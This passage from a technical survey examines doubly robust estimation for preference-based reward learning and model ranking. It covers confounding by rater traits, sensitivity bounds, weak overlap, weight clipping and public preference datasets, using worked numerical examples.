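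Their test also uses IMDb reviews and a sentiment classifier, but with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The trained policy's reviews had an average reward, out of a maximum of 1, of about 0.95 when both models were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was right, and below 0.8 when neither was. The wrong auxiliary model was about as wrong as possible, since it reversed the true preferences. Ye and colleagues suspect that the reward model was also misspecified. If so, the theorem doesn't apply here, but the results still followed the expected pattern.

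### Results on human labels

Both methods have also been tested on real preference data, where the true preferences are unknown and a language model judges the results. The first dataset, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4o-mini compared DRPO's summaries with those of seven DPO variants and preferred DRPO's between 57.5% (against ORPO) and 98.5% (against IPO) of the time. Three of the variants are designed for randomly flipped labels, and it preferred DRPO's summaries to theirs 72.5% (Dr. DPO), 65.0% (rDPO) and 63.5% (cDPO) of the time.

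The researchers attribute these results to robustness, because the available reference policy was trained on a filtered version of the data and so was somewhat wrong. This is plausible, but they didn't run the comparison with a correct reference policy, so other differences between the methods could explain the margins. The judge was also told to favour the shorter summary if both were clear, so some of the margin could come from length.

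The results on HH-RLHF are more mixed. On prompts from the dataset, DRPO with a flexible preference model did best. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, it beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. The researchers also tested each method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of more general instructions, using GPT-4-Turbo to compare its answers with the starting model's. Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on the same benchmark and report identical figures for the baselines the two papers share, so the two sets of results are probably comparable.

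| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 84.1% | 83.9% |

DRPO is less than one point ahead of plain DPO before the length adjustment, and six points behind Dr. DPO. The researchers attribute this to flipped labels in HH-RLHF, which Dr. DPO is designed to handle and DRPO's preference model is not. That seems right to me, since double robustness concerns how the answers were sampled and how well the model predicts the labels, and takes the labels themselves as given.

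VRPO's lead seems to come from its added terms, because the version of DPO it builds on, which uses a different loss, scored only 79.5% without them. On TL;DR, where the reference policy was wrong, VRPO still beat DPO, but by less than on HH-RLHF.

### Confounded labels

In DRPO's data model, the reference policy generates two answers to a prompt, and "a human expert" picks one. The chance of each choice depends only on the prompt and the answers. No variable identifies the expert, so neither nuisance model can account for a trait that affects who labels what. VRPO has the same data model.

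In the medical example, DRPO converges to a win rate of 58% for the policy that writes more detailed answers. But only 42% of all raters would choose the detailed answer, so among all raters that policy would win 46.8% of the time:

$$0.5+(0.9-0.5)(0.42-0.5)=0.468$$

So DRPO would recommend a policy that most raters like less than the old one. This can happen even when both of its nuisance models are exactly right by DRPO's definition, since an outcome model that predicts 70% fits the recorded labels perfectly.

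DRPO's setup rules out one kind of confounding. If a single reference policy generates the answers from the prompt alone, raters with different traits get the same mix of answers to the same prompt. This is a small randomised experiment, and a developer who generated the answers with their own model knows its propensities by design. But the setup doesn't randomise who sees which prompt. When users judge answers to their own queries, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe as common, the labels for a technical prompt still come mostly from people who ask technical questions.

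The protection within a prompt can also fail if the reference policy is a mixture of models. Suppose experts mostly use a newer model that writes longer answers. Expertise then affects which answers a rater compares, even for the same prompt, and you couldn't detect this from an accurate estimate of the overall mixture.

If the dataset records expertise, a developer could combine DRPO with the reward loss's correction for raters by multiplying DRPO's weight for the answers by the weight for the rater. In the medical example, the rater weight is 0.3 for experts and 2.4 for everyone else, which brings the win rate to 46.8%. None of the papers on DRPO, VRPO or DR-CPO tests this combination, and multiplying the weights would make the estimate noisier.

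### Randomly assigned texts

DR-CPO deals with confounding by randomising who reads what. Each reader gets one text $T$ and gives it a rating $S$. The target is the average rating if people drawn at random from the population read texts drawn at random from a language model $f$. The estimator is

$$\hat V(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_f(T_i)}{P_R(T_i)}\big(S_i-\hat g(T_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P_f(\tilde T_j)}{P_0(\tilde T_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde T_j)$$

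Here $P_f$ is the probability of a text under $f$, $P_R$ is its probability under the experiment, and $\hat g$ predicts its average rating. The extra texts $\tilde T_j$ in the second sum come from a fixed language model $P_0$ and need no ratings.

The experimenter chooses $P_R$, so the propensity is correct by design. Developers can therefore train the outcome model on confounded data, which is often much more plentiful. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* gives the example of hate speech, where the people most likely to read hateful posts are also the most likely to rate them highly. An outcome model trained on their ratings would score hateful text too highly, and the residuals from randomly assigned readers would correct this error.

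For text, however, knowing the assignment probabilities isn't enough. If an experiment assigns 1,000 texts with equal probability, $P_R$ is 1/1,000 for each of them and zero for every other text. A language model mostly writes texts that aren't among the 1,000, and the known probabilities don't help with those. To generalise, the developer has to treat the 1,000 texts as a sample from a wider distribution and estimate that distribution. The researchers estimated $P_R$ with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. Random assignment still guarantees that readers' traits are unrelated to the texts they get, but the guarantee against a wrong outcome model now depends on that estimate.

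The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and two randomised datasets. In one, annotators marked social media comments as hateful or not. In the other, people read short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared texts from different methods on 2,000 prompts per dataset. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2.2 percentage points either side of each estimate.

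| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| DR-CPO beats fine-tuning alone | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| DR-CPO beats the outcome model alone | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO beats weighting alone | 51.8% | 44.1% |
| Weighting alone beats fine-tuning alone | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Weighting alone beats the outcome model alone | 53.8% | 54.2% |

DR-CPO did best on hate speech, although its lead over weighting alone could be due to chance. On the Hong Kong data it clearly lost to weighting alone, probably because the outcome model added more noise than it removed. That model was a linear regression on word categories, used because language models predicted these ratings poorly. All the effects are small. The judgements were also hard to make, as human annotators barely agreed on the Hong Kong texts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

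To test how confounding affects each method, the researchers trained the outcome model on the Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed, so that the most persuasive texts appeared the least persuasive. They kept the correct ratings for the weighted residuals. They then compared each method's confounded and unconfounded versions on 600 pairs.

| Method | Unconfounded version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
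| Outcome model alone | 54.6% | 50.6% to 58.6% |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% | 41.6% to 49.6% |
| Weighting alone (no outcome model) | 50.5% | 46.5% to 54.5% |

Confounding hurt the method that relies on the outcome model alone, as expected. DR-CPO did better with the reversed ratings, which the theory doesn't predict and the researchers don't explain. I wouldn't read much into the improvement, because the intervals seem to cover only the choice of test pairs and not the variation between training runs. Reversing every rating is also a crude way to simulate confounding, which normally changes who rates what without changing the ratings each person would give.

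DR-CPO works with single ratings and leaves pairwise comparisons for future work. DRPO later extended double robustness to pairwise comparisons but did not include the random assignment of raters.

### Ranking models from preference data

The same tools can rank existing language models instead of training new ones. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena show users answers from two models and usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMLRank, which allows other definitions of a model's score, such as its average win rate against the others. In DMLRank, the propensity is the chance that a given pair of models gets a human label on a given prompt, and the outcome model predicts the label.

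If the score is a function $F$ of the choice rates $\mu$, the method averages

$$F(\hat\mu)+\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{S_{jk}}{\hat\pi_{jk}}\,J_{jk}(\hat\mu)\,\big(L_{jk}-\hat\mu_{jk}\big)$$

over prompts, where $S_{jk}$ is 1 if models $j$ and $k$ got a label and $J_{jk}$ measures how strongly their choice rate affects the score. For average win rates, $F$ is linear and the estimator is doubly robust. For Bradley–Terry scores it is only debiased, meaning insensitive to small errors. Suppose the true choice rate between two models is 70%, a lead of 0.85, but the outcome model predicts 90%. Even with perfect propensities, the corrected lead is 2.20 − 0.2/0.09 ≈ −0.02, so a large error in the outcome model survives the correction.

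In Frauen and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 prompts, debiasing cut the error in average win rates from 0.38 to 0.15. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 17% of the time with the outcome model alone and 94% of the time after debiasing. For Bradley–Terry scores, coverage rose from 9% to 90%. On 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models, debiasing changed the scores only a little, but the outcome model alone gave intervals of almost zero width, which would make a leaderboard look far more certain than it is.

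Frauen and colleagues also derive the best way to spend a labelling budget. The probability of labelling a pair increases with how much people disagree about it and how much it affects the scores, and decreases with the cost of the label. Every pair has a minimum probability. The developer sets these probabilities and therefore knows the propensities. In their simulation, this method reduced the error in average win rates by about 8% compared with random labelling, although the confidence intervals overlap.

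The method assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets a label is unrelated to which answer the rater would choose. For Chatbot Arena, the recorded context was a toxicity score and a numerical summary of the prompt's words, with nothing about the user. A developer could add rater traits if the dataset had them. Frauen and colleagues warn that if labelling depends on something unrecorded, debiasing alone can't remove the bias, and they suggest reporting a range of possible scores instead.

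## What happens when the rater trait that matters is not recorded?

Double robustness does not protect against a confounder missing from the dataset. In the earlier example, 65% of the expert and casual raters combined would choose the long answer. If the column that identifies the experts is deleted, the developer sees that 500 of the 1,000 raters labelled the comparison and 400 of those chose the long answer.

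With no trait to condition on, the best possible propensity model gives every rater a 0.5 chance of labelling, and the best possible outcome model predicts 0.80. Both fit the observed data perfectly. But both leave out expertise so, as before, the residuals cancel and the doubly robust estimate is 0.80.

The proof of double robustness requires raters who label a comparison to choose at the same rate as similar raters who don't. Here the 500 raters without a label are 100 experts, 90 of whom would choose the long answer, and 400 casual raters, 160 of whom would. That is 50%, against 80% among those who labelled. With $R=1$ for raters who gave a label, the bias is

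$$P(R=0)\times\big[P(\text{long}\mid R=1)-P(\text{long}\mid R=0)\big]=0.5\times(0.80-0.50)=0.15$$

Neither nuisance model appears in this formula, so better models can't reduce the bias. More raters don't reduce it either, because they only narrow the confidence interval around 0.80. The 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.84 with 1,000 raters and lies within 0.004 of 0.80 with 100,000.

No test on these data can reveal the problem, because a different population would produce the same data. Suppose all raters are alike, and each has a 50% chance of labelling the comparison and an 80% chance of choosing the long answer. Half of them would again supply a label, and 80% of the labels would again favour the long answer, but the estimate of 0.80 would be correct. Any method that uses only these labels must give the same estimate for both populations.

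### How far off could the estimate be?

If all 500 raters who gave no label would have chosen the short answer, the true share who prefer the long one is 400 out of 1,000, or 0.40. If they would all have chosen the long answer, the share is 0.90. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about the missing labels, and their difference always equals the share of raters who gave no label.

The long answer's lead in reward is between −0.41 and 2.20, so the bounds don't show which answer most raters prefer. For most preference data they would be useless. If only one rater in 1,000 labels a given kind of comparison, and 80% of those labels favour the long answer, the bounds on the share of all raters who prefer it are 0.0008 and 0.9998.

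A sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how strongly the hidden trait may act. The marginal sensitivity model, which *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies to logged decisions, limits its effect on the odds of labelling:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e(C,U)\,/\,[1-e(C,U)]}{e(C)\,/\,[1-e(C)]}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

Here $e(C)$ is the propensity given the recorded traits, and $e(C,U)$ is the propensity given both the recorded traits and the hidden trait $U$. If $\Gamma=1$, the hidden trait has no effect on who labels. If $\Gamma=2$, it can at most double or halve the odds that a rater labels.

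| Limit $\Gamma$ | Possible chance of labelling | Share who would choose the long answer | Long answer's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.85 to 1.73 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0 to 1.95 |
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.41 to 2.20 |

In the row for $\Gamma=2$, a rater whose chance of labelling was 1/3 represents three raters, and one whose chance was 2/3 represents 1.5. At one extreme, the 100 raters who chose the short answer each represent three, so they account for 300 of the 1,000 raters and leave 700 for the long answer. At the other extreme, they each represent 1.5, so they account for 150 and leave 850.

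Expertise changes the odds of labelling by a factor of four in either direction, so $\Gamma=4$ is the correct limit in this example. The interval already reaches the true value of 0.65 at $\Gamma=2.5$, because expertise only partly predicts the choice. The table also shows that a hidden trait would have to change the odds of labelling by more than a factor of four before most raters could actually prefer the short answer.

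The method still works when labels are rare. With one label per 1,000 raters, $\Gamma=2$ gives a range of 0.60 to 0.90, while the worst-case bounds are uninformative.

The data can't determine $\Gamma$, so the developer has to choose a value and justify it. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) bounds the error from hidden confounding at a multiple of the measured confounding from recorded variables. A developer who records age and country could then ask what would happen if a hidden trait mattered twice as much as those two. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) shows that limiting the average strength of hidden confounding, instead of its maximum, can give tighter bounds. This approach would suit a trait that strongly affects only a few raters.

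*Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) bounds the share of people affected by hidden confounding. It also warns that a study that adjusts for many confounders can look more fragile than one that adjusts for none, because the two analyses measure departures from different assumptions. Ranking preference datasets by the $\Gamma$ at which their conclusions change would therefore be a mistake.

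Better outcome prediction narrows the interval, according to *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022). If 99% of the labels in the example favoured the long answer, $\Gamma=2$ would give a range of only 98.5% to 99.25%. The gain is smaller for reward models, because that range corresponds to a lead in reward of 4.18 to 4.89, which is about as wide as the interval for the original 80%.

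### Helpful and harmless raters

The best-known experiment on confounding by raters is the case study by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in which each rater judges responses by one criterion, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The prompts are either requests for help or attempts to provoke harmful answers. $\rho$ is the probability that a prompt's type matches the rater's criterion. At $\rho=1$ they always match, as in the original HH-RLHF data, and at $\rho=0.5$ they are unrelated.

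Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two aims, with synthetic labels for the mismatched ones. All three reward models received the rater's aim and were small networks on top of a frozen Llama 3 model:

- The base model takes the aim as one more input.
- The multihead model learns one representation of the text and has a separate output for each aim.
- The adversarial model is a multihead model with a penalty if a second network can guess the rater's aim from the text representation. This discourages it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut.

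The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| $\rho$ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

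At $\rho=1$, all three models score just below 55% on mismatched cases, having lost between half and three-quarters of the advantage over guessing that they had at $\rho=0.5$. Their accuracy on matched cases goes up, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would conclude that the more confounded dataset was better.

The adversarial penalty helps more when mismatched cases are rare, as long as the training data includes some. It adds 2.6 points to the multihead model's accuracy on these cases at $\rho=0.9$, compared with 0.8 points at $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=1$, where there are no mismatched cases to learn from, the adversarial model does worst of the three.

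None of these models was doubly robust, because they had no propensity weights and no correction from residuals. At $\rho=0.9$ a propensity model could have given each mismatched label nine times the weight of a matched one, but at $\rho=1$ there would have been no mismatched labels to weight. Because the models were given the aim, the experiment mainly tests the effect of poor overlap, and hiding the aim would have made the task harder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe a user's aim. They suggest inferring it from demographics, past interactions or the reasons people give for their choices.

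### The nearest test with a hidden trait

No published experiment seems to have tested a doubly robust reward model under confounding by rater traits, whether recorded or hidden. The closest is in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), which estimates how well each of several language models would perform on average if everyone used it. In its setting, users choose their own model, and a hidden user trait affects both the choice and the rating. For example, a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly.

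One approach combines three sources of data: a large usage log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts. The experiment and the simulator are provably enough to recover each model's average rating, and the log can only reduce random error. The proof assumes that the unrecorded rater trait doesn't affect the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. This assumption generally fails in conversations of several turns.

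One benchmark used 48 news articles, summaries from 20 models, scores from an AI judge and four kinds of simulated user. The table shows the typical error in a model's estimated average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after a doubly robust correction based on the randomised data.

| Data used to predict ratings | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
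| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Experiment, using text features learned from the log | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The correction helped only the method that relied entirely on confounded data. For the other methods, it added more error from noise than it removed from bias, which is unsurprising in experiments with 100 to 800 ratings. If 100 ratings were spread over 20 models, each model would get about five.

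Where the correction helped, it did so because of random assignment. Residuals from the log itself would have averaged about zero, as they did in the example with expertise deleted, and would have corrected nothing. DR-CPO uses randomly assigned readers for the same reason.

### What data collection could change

Assigning comparisons to raters at random removes confounding, even by traits that nobody recorded. If the developer picks 500 of the 1,000 raters at random and they all answer, about 250 will be experts and 250 casual raters. Of these, 225 and 100 respectively would choose the long answer, which gives the correct 65%. A much smaller sample would be enough to reveal the error, since 100 random raters give a confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.74. But confounding can return if raters can skip comparisons. The developer also can't learn from random assignment why raters disagree.

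Giving raters prompts that someone else wrote breaks the link between a rater's interests and the questions they judge. But a developer could still send medical prompts to doctors, which would restore the link between expertise and topic.

Researchers can adjust for recorded traits and use them to see which kinds of rater are missing from which comparisons, but they can't use them to confirm that every trait that matters was recorded.

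If several raters judge each comparison, the developer can estimate how often raters choose each answer and check whether recorded groups disagree about the same two answers. However, adding more self-selected raters does not make the sample more representative.

Asking the *same* rater twice gives different information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that there are two fixed camps, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces one. Repeated labels identify how much of the disagreement is persistent, through a simple formula:

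$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater contradicts their own earlier choice. With choices coded as +1 or −1, $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their average choice. Letting raters abstain identifies how often they have no preference.

In the example, two different raters among those who labelled would disagree 32% of the time. If all raters were alike, one rater asked the same question twice would also contradict themselves 32% of the time. With experts and casual raters mixed together, that falls to 24%. Asking raters twice would therefore show that a hidden trait exists, but not that it affects who labels. The formula also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's tastes. Raters who remember their first answer would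 make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data.

Knowing which labels come from the same person also matters for a developer who wants the average of people's rewards rather than their average choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that anonymous comparisons can't identify this average, even without confounding. A developer can correct for this approximately by pairing each label with another from the same rater. The correction can be exact if every type of rater labels every comparison, but it then uses only the comparisons on which all types agree.

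In the example, one expert and one casual rater both choose the long answer 36% of the time and both choose the short one 6% of the time. Agreement is informative because half the logarithm of these 6-to-1 odds, about 0.90, is exactly the average of the two groups' reward leads. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss that trains a language model directly can use the other 58% of pairs, which disagree, so a developer who wants to use all the data has to train separate reward models.

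Strong assumptions can sometimes replace rater identities. In a toy experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model that correctly assumed two kinds of rater recovered both sets of preferences from anonymous labels. With real raters, the number of kinds is unknown, and even a correct mixture model would describe only the people who labelled.

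### Which public datasets come close?

Like MultiPref, four other public datasets have useful information about their raters or how the raters got their comparisons. They differ mainly in who wrote the prompts and how many people judged each one.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The raters themselves | One |
| Community Alignment | Supplied prompts first, then the raters' own | At least 10 for more than 2,500 sets of answers |
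| HelpSteer3-Preference | Existing collections of chatbot conversations | 3 to 5 |
| PreferRead | The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF | 3 |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed rater profiles. It links the ratings of 1,500 people in 8,011 conversations to pseudonymous identities and survey answers. But the participants chose their own topics, and older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. After adjusting for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues warn that this confounds comparisons between models.

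Overlap in PRISM is better than this might suggest. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the participants who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. The opening turn of each conversation is also safer to use than later turns. In later turns, participants saw only answers from the model they had rated highest in the opening turn, so their tastes determined what they compared.

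*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a much larger dataset with 233,319 comparisons from five countries. The supplied prompts seem more useful here than those raters wrote, because many people judged the same answers to the supplied prompts.

Raters for the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset judge prompts from other people's conversations, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes stricter entry requirements for raters of code, science and multilingual prompts. These requirements are sensible for quality, but they tie rater expertise to topic by design. The overall preference also averages only the three scores that agree most, which hides some of the disagreement a developer would need to see.

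PreferRead, described in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), comes closest to random assignment. Each participant judged ten comparisons, which the researchers picked pseudo-randomly while keeping the amount of reading similar for everyone. PreferRead covers only 1,000 comparisons, too few to train a good reward model but perhaps enough to check one. In a separate survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 15,000 people each saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. The survey's national samples and random prompts would suit a test of doubly robust reward learning well. A researcher could delete labels according to a known trait, hide the trait, and measure how far each method's estimates are from those obtained with the full data.

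## What happens when some comparisons are rare or both nuisance models are wrong?

If some kinds of rater rarely label some kinds of comparison, recording the right traits isn't enough for a reliable estimate. The guarantee still holds as the dataset grows toward infinity, but a real dataset may be far too small to benefit from it.

Suppose only 1% of the casual raters in the running example label the comparison, instead of 20%. Out of 1,000 raters, 400 experts and about five casual raters then supply labels. Each casual label has a weight of 100, because those five people represent 500 casual raters. If one of the five had chosen the other answer, the doubly robust estimate would move by 10 percentage points. Even with perfect nuisance models, the standard error rises from 0.027 to 0.11, and the developer would need about 17 times as many raters to restore the original precision.

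A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is a label's weight. It is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative. The effective sample size is 320 for the 500 labels in the original example and about 20 for the 405 labels here.

### Rare raters and rare texts

Weak overlap is a much bigger problem for methods that weight by the probability of a text than for those that weight by the kind of rater. With four kinds of rater and ten topics, a developer has only 40 labelling rates to estimate, and already knows them if they assigned the comparisons. A table of counts shows which combinations are rare, and the developer can pay for more labels for those combinations.

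The probability that a language model writes a given answer is a product over all its tokens, so the weight is too:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the new policy is 5% more likely than the reference policy to write each token, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 for a 100-token answer and about 39 billion for a 500-token answer. More generally, if each token's log ratio lies between $-L$ and $L$, the weight for an answer of $T$ tokens can be anywhere from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$, as *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) points out.

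Most answers have less extreme weights, because token ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found that the logarithm of the weight roughly follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation that grows with the square root of the answer's length. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for one token, it is 0.5 for 100 tokens, 1 for 400 and 2 for 1,600. If the distribution is exactly normal, the effective sample sizes at those three lengths are 78%, 37% and 2% of the number of answers.

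These papers are about reinforcement learning in which a slightly older version of the model wrote the training texts, but the arithmetic is the same for DRPO. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard workaround of weighting each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. This is more stable but only approximately correct, because it ignores how differently the two models would have written the earlier tokens. Another workaround is to take the geometric mean of the ratios, which turns 131 back into 1.05. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that this stops the variance from exploding. However, a weight of 1.05 doesn't correct for an answer being 131 times rarer in the data than it should be, so it can't supply the propensity half of double robustness.

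### Capping the weights

The usual remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. The table shows the effect of a cap of 20 in the example where 1% of casual raters label the comparison. The propensities are correct throughout, and the true share is 0.65.

| Outcome model | Weights | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Uncapped | 0.65 | 0.11 |
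| Right | Capped at 20 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 for everyone | Uncapped | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for everyone | Capped at 20 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Clipping makes the estimate more precise, and it adds no bias if the outcome model is right. But if the outcome model is wrong, the estimate is far off even when the propensity model is perfect. A casual rater's label should have a weight of 100 but is capped at 20, so the correction removes only a fifth of the outcome model's error for casual raters. More data won't remove the rest unless the cap also rises. Clipping therefore gives up the guarantee that a correct propensity model is enough, and relies on the outcome model for the raters about whom it has the least data.

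*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for a single token when the ratio is clipped to between $1-c$ and $1+c$. The remaining bias comes only from tokens whose probability changed by more than the fraction $c$. If a token's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.15 and $c$ is 0.2, the clipped ratio accounts for 0.02 of the change and leaves 0.03 uncorrected.

With whole answers, a fixed cap also affects long answers more than short ones. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplied the ratios up to each token and limited the product to between 0.5 and 5. The share of tokens that hit a limit kept rising with position in the text. Limits that widened with position kept the share at around 5–10%. In preference data, a fixed cap would therefore leave the scores of long answers more dependent on the outcome model. If that model overrates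 length, its scores would be corrected least for long answers, where its error is largest.

DRPO's training loss clips the weights to a range around 1, but the proofs in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* assume an upper limit on the unclipped weights. The theory therefore doesn't quite describe the method as the researchers ran it. The bound on the bias also grows in proportion to the assumed limit, so it could be too loose to be useful for long answers.

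### Overlap between features

Because no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of possible answers, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap only between latent features, the underlying properties of the text that determine the reward. Some belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic ($Z^X$). Others depend on the answer, such as its correctness or tone ($Z^T$ for the first answer and $Z'^T$ for the second). Formally, every combination must be possible:

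$$0<P(Z^X=z^X,\,Z^T=z^T,\,Z'^T=z'^T)<1$$

If this holds and there is no confounding, the choice rate for an unlabelled comparison equals the average rate for labelled comparisons with the same features. A propensity model for raters can then also be small, because it needs only the features that matter, not the full text.

But nobody has a list of these features, so a reward model has to learn them from the same data. This is hard when the features are strongly correlated, even without confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with UltraFeedback, where each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and computed the labels from it. They then built training sets with different correlations between the two scores, and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry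 reward models on only the text and labels. The table gives test accuracy on new comparisons.

| Correlation in training | Same correlation in test | Negative correlation in test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

As with the simulated robots, an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because accuracy on similar data hardly changes. When the correlation is reversed, the model loses almost half of its advantage over guessing. The gap at zero correlation may exist because comparisons are harder when the two features point in opposite directions. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic.

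Every combination of features still occurs in these training sets, so enough data would fix the problem. A developer who had recorded the features could also give the rare combinations more weight. If truthfulness and instruction-following were each high half the time and low the other half, a correlation of 0.9 would leave only 2.5% of answers truthful but bad at following instructions. Each of those answers would have to be counted ten times, which would reduce the effective sample size.

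### Two imperfect models

In practice both nuisance models will be somewhat wrong. In the original example, 80% of experts and 20% of casual raters label the comparison, and 90% of experts and 40% of casual raters would choose the long answer. Suppose the propensity model estimates 0.7 for experts and 0.3 for casual raters, and the outcome model estimates 0.85 and 0.5.

| Method | Estimate | Error |
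|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.675 | +0.025 |
| Weighting alone | 0.648 | −0.002 |
| Doubly robust | 0.670 | +0.020 |

Combining the models barely improves on the outcome model. Weighting alone is almost exactly right, but only by luck. It overcounts experts by 14% and undercounts casual raters by a third, and these errors nearly cancel in the votes for the long answer. They don't cancel for the short answer, whose estimated share is 0.257 when the true share is 0.35, so the two estimated shares add up to only 0.905. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the shares add up to 1, but it puts the long answer's share at 0.716, the worst estimate of all. A reward model trained with a weighted loss would converge to 0.716, because only the ratio of the weighted votes affects its optimum.

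The bias formula from earlier can be rearranged to show when the correction helps:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right)(\hat m-m)\right]$$

For each kind of rater, the doubly robust estimate multiplies the outcome model's error by $1-e/\hat e$. For casual raters this factor is 1/3, so an error of +0.10 becomes +0.033. For experts it is −1/7, so an error of −0.05 becomes +0.007. Both errors get smaller, but they now have the same sign and no longer offset each other. If the outcome model had predicted 0.46 for casual raters instead of 0.5, its overall error would have been 0.005, and the doubly robust estimate's would have been 0.014.

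The formula also shows that overestimating a propensity is much safer than underestimating it. If $\hat e$ is too high, the correction is too small but still helps. If $\hat e$ is less than half the true value, the correction overshoots enough to increase the error. For example, if the true propensity is 0.02 and the model estimates 0.002, the correction multiplies the outcome model's error by nine and reverses its sign.

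### Kang and Schafer's simulation

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) is the best-known demonstration that this can go badly wrong. Its simulation is loosely based on a study of dieting and body mass index among high-school students. The true average outcome is 210, but half the outcomes are missing. The observed outcomes average 200 and the missing ones 220.

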